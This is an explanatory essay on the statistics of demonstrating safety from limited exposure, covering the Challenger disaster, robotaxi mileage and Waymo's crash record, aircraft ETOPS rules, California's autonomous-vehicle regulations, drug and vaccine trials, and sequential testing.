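When NASA launched the Space Shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, the Shuttle had a short clean record, and opinions within NASA about the risk differed widely. Challenger broke apart soon after take-off, killing its crew of seven. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) counts 24 successful Shuttle flights before the accident. For that record, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the loss rate at 12.5%, and the exact calculation gives 11.7%, so the record was compatible with losing about one flight in nine.

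NASA's management believed the risk was far lower. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Twenty-four successful flights could not settle the disagreement, because a run that long had a 79% chance of happening at the engineers' rate and a 99.98% chance at management's. Supporting even the engineers' figure at 95% confidence would have required about 300 successful flights, or 60 years of flying at NASA's pace of about five a year. Management's figure would have required 300,000 flights.

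IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces management's number to a 1985 NASA safety analysis, not to flight data. The analysis put the probability of a fracture in the booster rocket's case or joints at 1 in 100,000, a figure the agency's chief engineer defended after the accident as engineering judgement. An earlier study by a contractor had put the chance of losing a Shuttle during launch between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The study's overseers had chosen low failure rates for the boosters, although other solid-fuel rockets had failed between once in 59 launches and once in 34. However, a NASA director later told the Los Angeles Times, in *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, that the official estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000.

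One accident was much more informative about these claims than 24 successes. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as management claimed, the chance of losing a Shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 22%. The loss made management's figure very hard to believe but was consistent with the engineers'. After one loss in 25 flights, the upper bound on the risk per flight rose to about 18%.

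Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of the early missions. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A press account on the website collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. These figures come from a model and are uncertain, but at 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have had an 8% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) finds that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

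One of those causes was already visible on several of the successful flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints. Feynman criticised officials for treating the safe return of these flights as evidence that erosion was acceptable. In one case the gas had eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. The designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so Feynman considered any erosion a warning.

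The damage was also worse in cold weather, and IEEE Spectrum reports that NASA launched Challenger in record low temperatures. The 24 earlier flights took place in mostly warmer conditions, so they could not support even the 12% bound for a launch that morning.

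## Robotaxis: how many miles it takes to show they are safe

Cars accumulate exposure far faster than Space Shuttles did, but a death is also far less likely on any given mile than the loss of a Shuttle was on any given flight. *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the best-known calculation of how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers, or safer. Google's 55 test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

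In 2013, 32,719 people were killed on American roads, and Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles. The benchmark is the resulting rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock ask three questions about it.

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3/0.0000000109, by the rule of three). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years.

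The second question is how many miles it takes to estimate the death rate to within 20% when deaths do occur. After x deaths, the 95% interval extends about 1.96/√x of the estimate to either side. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the benchmark rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

The third question is how many miles it would take to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, if they really are. The answer depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. Kalra and Paddock give 5 billion miles for a power of 50%, at which the test would miss the improvement half the time, and 11 billion miles for a power of 80%.

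| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if the harm never occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the benchmark, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

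Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. They recommend other methods, such as simulation, along with pilot programmes and regulations that change as evidence arrives. Their calculation leaves out evidence gathered before the driving, which a Bayesian method would include. But it is optimistic in treating the human death rate as known and fixed, although the rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

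### Why some comparisons need far fewer miles

If H is the human rate and A is the improvement as a fraction, the formula for the third question is

n = (1 − A)(1.645 + 0.842)² / (A²H),

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to 80% power. For a 20% improvement this comes to about 124/H. The cars must therefore drive far enough for human drivers to cause about 124 harms, whatever the harm is. Over that distance the safer cars would cause about 99. The gap of 25 is two and a half times the random variation in a count of 99, which is about √99, or 10. With fewer miles, luck could easily hide the difference.

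Human drivers cause 124 deaths in 11 billion miles. Reported injuries are 71 times as frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so human drivers cause 124 injuries in 161 million miles (124/0.00000077).

A larger improvement also shortens the test, because the gap between the two counts is easier to distinguish from luck. Kalra and Paddock's formula requires 215 billion miles to show a 5% improvement. For an 80% improvement it gives 177 million miles, which must be too low because even a record without any deaths has to cover 275 million. The formula relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 harms are expected.

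The exact bounds for records that contain harms solve this problem. If the test allows two deaths, the constant is 6.30. Dividing it by the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile gives a required distance of 578 million miles. Over that distance, cars that are 80% safer than human drivers would cause 1.26 deaths on average, with an 87% chance of no more than two. The required distance is therefore less than 600 million miles for cars that are 80% safer, compared with 11 billion for cars that are 20% safer.

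A regulator could also set a lower standard, such as the non-inferiority test that Kalra and Paddock mention. This test shows only that the cars are not worse than people by more than a small margin. If the margin is 20% and the cars are 20% safer, the gap between the limit and the true rate doubles, so the required distance falls to a quarter, or about 2.8 billion miles.

### Waymo's injury record

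Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as far as RAND's imaginary fleet. Waymo's published safety statistics cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They compare Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

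| Most serious outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human figures as exact, so they cover only chance variation in Waymo's own count. Even so, chance cannot explain reductions this large. Waymo uses the same methods as its peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, which Kusano and colleagues published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025.

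The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash reports on automated vehicles. They removed many duplicates, along with reports of events on private property, cars under manual control and minor scrapes such as a parking gate touching a car, which left 736 crashes. They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

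Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

The results varied by city. The IIHS press release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates that were lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with the 1.9 expected of human drivers. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate, so the Austin result didn't show whether the cars were more or less safe than human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21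 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

### What the miles can say about deaths

At RAND's benchmark rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the benchmark.

At least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, describes one in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash of an automated car with nobody inside. In the other, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. A second car then struck the fallen rider and drove off (Boing Boing, 2025).

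Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and does not publish them separately. That category contains only about three crashes, so at most three crashes in the comparison could have been fatal, not counting any whose police report Waymo had not obtained by publication.

RAND's benchmark is a poor match for Waymo's count. It divides deaths by miles driven on all American roads, including freeways. Waymo counts its own cars involved in fatal crashes, whoever caused them, and an equivalent human count would include both cars in a fatal collision between two human drivers. The data Teoh and colleagues collected on human drivers allow a closer match. On surface streets in the four urban areas they studied, drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

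At that rate, human drivers would have six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer and a 15% chance of being in three or fewer. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths, but the evidence falls just short of 95% confidence if there were two fatal crashes and well short if there were three. The comparison is still rough because the human rate excludes Atlanta and is not weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives most.

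A 95% reduction in serious crashes need not mean a 95% reduction in deaths. The same sources suggest that, among human drivers, roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or death is fatal. For Waymo, the share would be at least two out of about three, though three crashes are far too few to establish a pattern.

Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths. Its evidence on deaths is indirect. Its cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk, and in simulation they avoided most of the fatal crashes that its researchers reconstructed. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan whom Waymo quotes, says only that the company now drives enough to compare crash rates directly.

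### Disputes over the comparison

#### Which roads and which drivers

Crash rates vary widely between streets, so the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo takes human crash rates from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day because public mileage data do not include it. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, and San Francisco's includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate at the time. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 for Teoh and colleagues.

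That fivefold difference is less damaging than it looks, because the two analyses also count Waymo's crashes differently. Across all cities, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars, against a benchmark of 3.77. The IIHS figures are 0.28 and 1.49. Each of Waymo's rates is about two and a half times the corresponding IIHS rate, so the reductions are similar, at 82% and 81%. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

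The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this average a legitimate comparison but caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo says nobody has reliable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers. But it cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years.

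#### Crashes that people never report

Robotaxi companies must report small collisions that most drivers would settle between themselves or ignore. According to estimates Waymo uses, people fail to report 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. Comparing reported crash rates directly would therefore make robotaxis look worse against human drivers than they are.

Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the missing 32%. Without this correction, the expected number of human crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The conclusion would still hold, but the published interval leaves out the uncertainty in the correction. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not report, but that judgment is subjective, and many crash descriptions lacked detail.

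#### Fault and crashes without contact

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which seems to work against the company. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers found only one in which a moving Waymo ran into somebody and could plausibly share the blame. In that crash, the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica.

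A robotaxi that is hit may still be at fault, because a car that brakes without reason or stops in a bad place can cause others to crash. Counting every collision captures much of this risk, but it misses crashes that the robotaxi causes without being touched. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in the right lane. A driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo reported the crash to the regulator, but its comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car. Waymo says this is because police data on human drivers omit such vehicles too. The exclusion treats robotaxis and human drivers the same way, but it would hide a real difference if robotaxis stop in dangerous places more often than people do.

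Empty cars make the injury figures harder to interpret. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS analysis, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

#### Who supplies the data

Waymo designed the main comparison, selected the benchmark and supplied the mileage. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis, and federal rules require it to report the crashes. The IIHS study analyzed the data independently, but the mileage and crash descriptions still came from Waymo. Omissions in a company's data could make both analyses misleading. The federal regulator took action against Cruise, a former competitor, for not fully reporting a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

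Outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for American robotaxi companies other than Waymo, because those companies publish little or no mileage. Waymo's record is not evidence of how safe the other companies' cars are.

Even if Waymo's cars never crashed, they drive too few miles in San Francisco to noticeably change the citywide number of traffic injuries or deaths. They drove 13.5 million miles there in 2024, while people drove 10.5 billion in the wider urban area. Streetsblog NYC (2026) raises a different objection, that city streets have not become safer since Waymo arrived. Traffic injuries in San Francisco went from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27.

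### The cost of waiting for proof

A regulator who waits for certainty leaves human drivers on the road longer. In a 2017 RAND study that Waymo cites, Kalra and Groves compared releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that the earlier release prevented more harm.

Suppose self-driving cars replaced a tenth of American driving. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would kill about 3,270 people a year over those miles. Cars that were 20% safer would save about 650 of them, and cars that were 20% more dangerous would kill about 650 more. If these were the only possibilities and only the number of deaths mattered, releasing the cars would be the better choice once the probability that they were safer passed 50%, and waiting for 95% confidence would lead to more deaths on average.

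The argument is weakest where there is little evidence, because it assumes that the cars are already at least slightly safer than human drivers, which is what the miles were supposed to establish. That assumption is reasonable for Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, but outsiders have no basis for making it about a company that hides its mileage. A failed release can also delay the benefits. Teoh and colleagues note that the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018 and the Cruise crash in 2023 were enough to shut down both programmes and reduce public confidence.

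Another objection is that cheap robotaxis could increase traffic. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and replace only human driving, they would have to cover more than five times the miles they replaced before injury crashes rose. The objection is stronger where robotaxis draw people from buses or trains, because those trips add car miles.

Regulators can also usually choose a partial expansion, and they can expand in one setting while holding back in another. If self-driving cars did a tenth of American driving, they would cover in two weeks the 11 billion miles needed to answer RAND's hardest question, so a much smaller expansion could reach that total within months.

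In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures, and the new incidents came after its corrections. The 271 million miles and the low injury rate did not resolve the department's concern, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company said that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended commercial freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*) but continued to carry passengers on city streets.

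## Exposure minimums in regulation: aircraft, driverless vehicles and medicines

Regulators often require a fixed minimum amount of exposure. Some minimums are large enough to measure how often something goes wrong. Others are thousands of times too small to show that a system is as safe as the one it replaces, and regulators combine the resulting data with other evidence.

### Twin-engine aircraft far from an airport

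If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. For many years, US rules generally kept such aircraft within an hour's flying time of a suitable airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relaxed this limit in steps, allowing 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. Flights beyond the normal limit are called extended operations, or ETOPS.

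The current requirements are in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its airworthiness standards. Under the standard route to approval, the world fleet of each airframe-engine combination must accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours. A twin-engine aircraft accumulates two engine-hours for every hour it flies, so about 31 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year would reach the minimum in a year. The fleet must also have at most 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. If the rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer can get the 120-minute approval only with a list of corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

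The FAA (2007) justifies the 250,000-hour minimum by saying that a "meaningful evaluation" needs about that much experience. The arithmetic supports this, since engines with a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would average five shutdowns in 250,000 hours. The table shows how often engines with different true rates would have five or fewer shutdowns in that time, and so meet the 180-minute limit.

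| True shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns expected in 250,000 hours | Chance of five or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 62% |
| 0.04 | 10 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 1.5% |

The minimum therefore separates an engine that is good enough for 120 minutes from one that is good enough for 180, but it is less reliable for smaller differences. The FAA compares the observed rate with the limit without adding a margin for chance. Five shutdowns in 250,000 hours is an observed rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but the 95% upper bound is 0.042. The observed rate also covers only the latest 12 months, so a fleet that took two years to collect its hours is judged on only part of them.

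Besides the count, the FAA requires the manufacturer to report every shutdown with its circumstances and cause, and usually to correct the causes if the rate is above the target. Under the FAA's earlier guidance, an aircraft approved for 120 minutes on this basis could move up to 180 after a year of service at 120. The FAA monitors the fleet after approval and can withdraw the approval.

### From one engine to two

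The most important harm, the loss of both engines, is far too rare to measure in 250,000 hours. The FAA used a relative risk model to support 180-minute diversions at a shutdown rate of 0.02. A simplified calculation shows why the single-engine shutdown rate is informative about the risk of losing both.

Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, here 0.00002, and T the longest diversion, here three hours. In any hour of flight, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down is 2r, or 0.00004. The chance that the other shuts down during the diversion is rT, or 0.00006. Multiplying them gives

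2r²T = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹,

or one double shutdown in about 420 million flight-hours. Because r is squared, halving the shutdown rate allows a diversion four times as long at the same risk.

By the rule of three, the fleet would have to fly 1.25 billion hours without a double shutdown to support the same figure directly, 10,000 times the minimum. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every hour as equally dangerous. In FAA data published in the Federal Register (2003), the shutdown rate was 6 to 16 times the fleet average during take-off and 2.5 to 4.5 times the average during the climb. The fewest shutdowns occur in cruise, when the aircraft is far from an airport.

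The multiplication is valid only if the two engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. In August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a fuel leak and glided to a landing in the Azores. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, double shutdowns would be about 17 times as frequent as the formula gives. This would almost certainly not show up in a record of five shutdowns.

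The case for independence therefore has to come from design and maintenance. The FAA requires at least three independent sources of electrical power, a fuel supply that survives all but extremely improbable failures, and a warning to the crew while they still have enough fuel to divert. It also restricts work on both engines during the same maintenance visit.

### How the Boeing 777 did without service experience

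Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 on 180-minute routes as soon as it entered service, before it had any service record. In 1994, the FAA set special conditions that replaced the 250,000 hours with five elements: design for reliability, lessons from earlier aircraft, tests, demonstrated reliability, and a system for tracking problems. The FAA considered none of them sufficient alone.

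The tests included 3,000 simulated flights, or cycles, for each type of engine and 1,000 flight cycles for a complete aircraft. They were meant to make faults appear. Most shutdowns happen early in a flight, so many short cycles give an engine more opportunities to fail than a few long ones. The tests were much too small to measure the shutdown rate. Even if each of the 3,000 engine cycles counted as an eight-hour flight, a test without a shutdown would give an upper bound of 0.125 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, six times the target.

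In 2003, the FAA reviewed the tests of the 777's three original engine types and found that the tests had produced signs of most of the failures that occurred early in service. Inspectors who took the engines apart had recorded the condition of the parts but classed it as a minor deviation from normal. Nobody had to investigate how the parts might deteriorate, and some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions. In response, the FAA kept the number of cycles at 3,000 but required a complete teardown afterwards and an analysis of anything abnormal. It also replaced the requirement for 1,000 flights by the aircraft with a demonstration under ETOPS conditions.

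Manufacturers can now choose this approach, known as Early ETOPS, for any new aircraft, or they can combine most of its requirements with at least 15,000 engine-hours of service. At the target rate of 0.02, an average of 0.3 shutdowns would occur in 15,000 hours. Even if none occurred, the upper bound on the rate would be ten times the target. That much service can expose common faults, but confidence in a low shutdown rate has to come from the design work and the tests.

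### California's driverless vehicles

California approved new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles, or 500,000 for vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

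After 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 3/50,000, or 60 per million miles. RAND's benchmark for human drivers is 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, about thirty times lower. Cars that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have a 39% chance of completing the phase without a crash. For deaths, the upper bound is more than 5,000 times RAND's benchmark. Waymo's fleet now covers 50,000 miles in about two hours.

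The two phases for light vehicles add up to 100,000 miles, which lowers the bound to 30 crashes per million miles if the records can be combined. It is doubtful that they can, because a safety driver in the first phase can prevent a crash that the software would have caused. Heavy vehicles have to drive much farther. A phase of 500,000 miles without a crash bounds their crash rate at 6 per million miles, and two such phases bound it at 3 per million. RAND's rate covers all vehicles, so it is only a rough comparison for heavy ones.

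The mileage requirement sets no maximum number of crashes. According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company applying to deploy driverless vehicles must submit its mileage and its reports of collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These events can be frequent enough to measure. A fault that occurs once per 1,000 miles would appear about 50 times in a phase, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 30%.

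#### Where the numbers came from

California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), written for the first draft of the rules, bases the 50,000 miles for light vehicles on testing data from companies that had already obtained driverless testing permits. It bases the 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles on how far they had driven in tests elsewhere and on their longer routes and higher speeds. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles because they serve more limited routes. None of these figures is based on a tolerable crash rate. The light-vehicle figure reflects how much testing successful applicants had usually done, which could be too much or too little to show that a car is safe.

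The department says that the minimums represent enough experience to apply for a permit, but that it "will not solely rely" on them. Its decision depends on the whole application, including the safety case. Before commercial deployment, the department must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules do not define this term.

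#### Miles from other states

Makers of light vehicles must drive all their minimum miles on public roads in California. They may submit evidence from elsewhere, but it does not reduce the requirement. The department requires this because these vehicles drive on complicated city streets, such as San Francisco's.

Makers of heavy vehicles may collect up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase outside California if they supply the corresponding safety reports and the conditions are the same as, or comparable to, those planned for California. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) defines comparable conditions as similar in important respects, including road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and road markings. The department decides whether they are similar enough.

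Miles from other states that pass this test count in full. If they are as informative as Californian miles, a phase without crashes puts an upper bound of 6 per million miles on the crash rate. If they provide no information about driving in California, only the 100,000 Californian miles are useful, and the bound rises to 30 per million. The record supports a bound between these two figures, depending on how much of the danger comes from conditions that the other states lack.

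### Medicines

The ICH E1 guideline, which regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on in 1994, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should have taken such a drug before it is approved, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

| Group | Upper bound if nobody has the side effect |
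|---|---|
| 1,500 people, including short-term use | 1 in 500 |
| 600 people for six months | 1 in 200 |
| 300 people for six months | 1 in 100 |
| 100 people for a year | 3 in 100 |

The last of these bounds appears in the guideline itself. The six-month group is meant to show whether common side effects become more or less frequent with time, and to reveal delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% of patients. Under the guideline, trials before approval are not expected to characterise side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The guideline calls for larger or longer trials when there is a specific concern, such as a harm seen in animals or with a related drug.

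The history of rotavirus vaccines, which ICH E1 does not cover, shows what such a concern can require. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The United States approved its first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, in August 1998. In July 1999, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending its use after 15 reports of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later analyses put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

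In the trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had an intussusception, as did one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The condition also occurs without vaccination, so an excess of one case in 10,000 infants was almost impossible to recognise.

The makers of the next two vaccines therefore ran much larger trials. Vesikari and colleagues (2006) tested RotaTeq in about 68,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. Within 42 days of any dose, six vaccinated infants and five who received the placebo had intussusception. Ruiz-Palacios and colleagues (2006) tested Rotarix in about 63,000 infants. Within 31 days of a dose, six vaccinated infants and seven others had intussusception.

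These comparisons included too few cases to exclude a doubling of the risk. The stronger evidence came from the weeks after the first dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. None of the roughly 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq had intussusception within 42 days of their first dose. If the vaccine had caused one case per 10,000 infants in that period, the chance of seeing none would have been about 3%.

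The trials were designed to detect a risk like RotaShield's, and they missed a smaller one. Monitoring after approval linked both vaccines to extra cases of intussusception, which the CDC estimates at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 infants in the United States. Among 34,000 infants, that is between 0.3 and 1.7 extra cases. Health authorities still recommend both vaccines because the vaccines prevent far more hospital admissions than they cause.

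### Measuring a rate or showing basic competence

What a minimum can establish depends on how many events to expect from a system that just meets the standard.

| Minimum or trial | Event and rate | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| ICH E1, 1,500 people | Side effect in 1 in 100 | 15 |
| ETOPS, 250,000 engine-hours | Engine shutdown, 0.02 per 1,000 hours | 5 |
| RotaTeq trial, 34,000 vaccinated infants | Extra intussusception, 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 |
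| California, 500,000 miles | Reported crash, 1.9 per million miles | 0.95 |
| ETOPS combined method, 15,000 engine-hours | Engine shutdown, 0.02 per 1,000 hours | 0.3 |
| ICH E1, 1,500 people | Side effect in 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 |
| California, 50,000 miles | Reported crash, 1.9 per million miles | 0.095 |
| ETOPS, 250,000 engine-hours | Double shutdown, 2.4 per billion flight-hours | 0.0003 |

When the expected count is about three or more, the minimum exposure is enough to measure the rate at least roughly or, if the record is clean, to show that the rate is probably below the standard. When the expected count is well below one, a clean record shows only basic competence, meaning that the system works in real conditions and has no frequent, serious fault. The same exposure can support the first kind of conclusion for one harm and only the second for another, as the entries for ICH E1 and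 ETOPS show.

Minimums that show basic competence are still worth having, because they take little effort and stop the worst systems early. But the regulator also needs other grounds for believing that the rate is low, such as California's safety cases or the FAA's engine teardowns. The booking agent's first stage of 10,000 tasks is also only a test of basic competence.

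## Checking the data while exposure accumulates

The travel company will check the booking agent's record before the 300,000th task. Checking does no harm, and it is the only way to stop a dangerous agent quickly. But if the company expands at the first favourable result, its risk of error will be higher than the 5% in an ordinary test, because that figure covers a single decision made at a point fixed in advance.

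### How repeated looks inflate the error

Medical researchers met this problem early because patients join a trial over several years and the organisers review the results every few months. Testing at the 5% level at every review raises the overall risk of declaring two equally good treatments different above 5%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates this overall risk and the stricter level at each review that would bring it back to 5%.

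| Number of looks | Overall risk of a false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the overall risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The risk grows by less than 5 points per look because successive looks share most of their data. But it keeps rising toward 100%, so a researcher who keeps testing long enough will eventually find a difference that isn't there. These figures are sometimes misquoted. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives 19% for five looks, while *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives Pocock's figure of 14%.

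Checking the booking agent's data before 300,000 tasks cannot produce a false pass, because even a record with no harms is too short to pass. The risk comes from continuing to run the agent after a harm. If an agent's harm rate is exactly the tolerable rate, and the company keeps running it and accepts whichever of the earlier gates for zero to four harms it clears first, the chance of a false pass rises from 5% to 12%.

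Car makers are also tempted to add miles after a failed test drive until the average looks acceptable. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out that an ordinary test does not allow this. They examine ways to shorten the test drives that makers use to validate driver assistance and automated driving.

### Wald's sequential test

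In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for data that arrive one piece at a time. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific rates. The travel company might choose its limit of one serious harm per 100,000 tasks as the unacceptable rate and one per million as the good rate. After each task, it asks how much more probable the record would be at the good rate than at the unacceptable one. With x harms in n tasks, the Poisson formula gives this likelihood ratio as

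0.1^x · e^(0.000009n).

Every 100,000 tasks without a harm multiply the ratio by about 2.5, and every harm divides it by 10.

The company then needs an upper and a lower boundary for the ratio. If it accepts a 5% chance of passing an agent at the unacceptable rate and a 5% chance of halting one at the good rate, Wald's boundaries are 19 (0.95/0.05) and 1/19. The company expands when the ratio reaches 19, halts when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise continues at the present scale.

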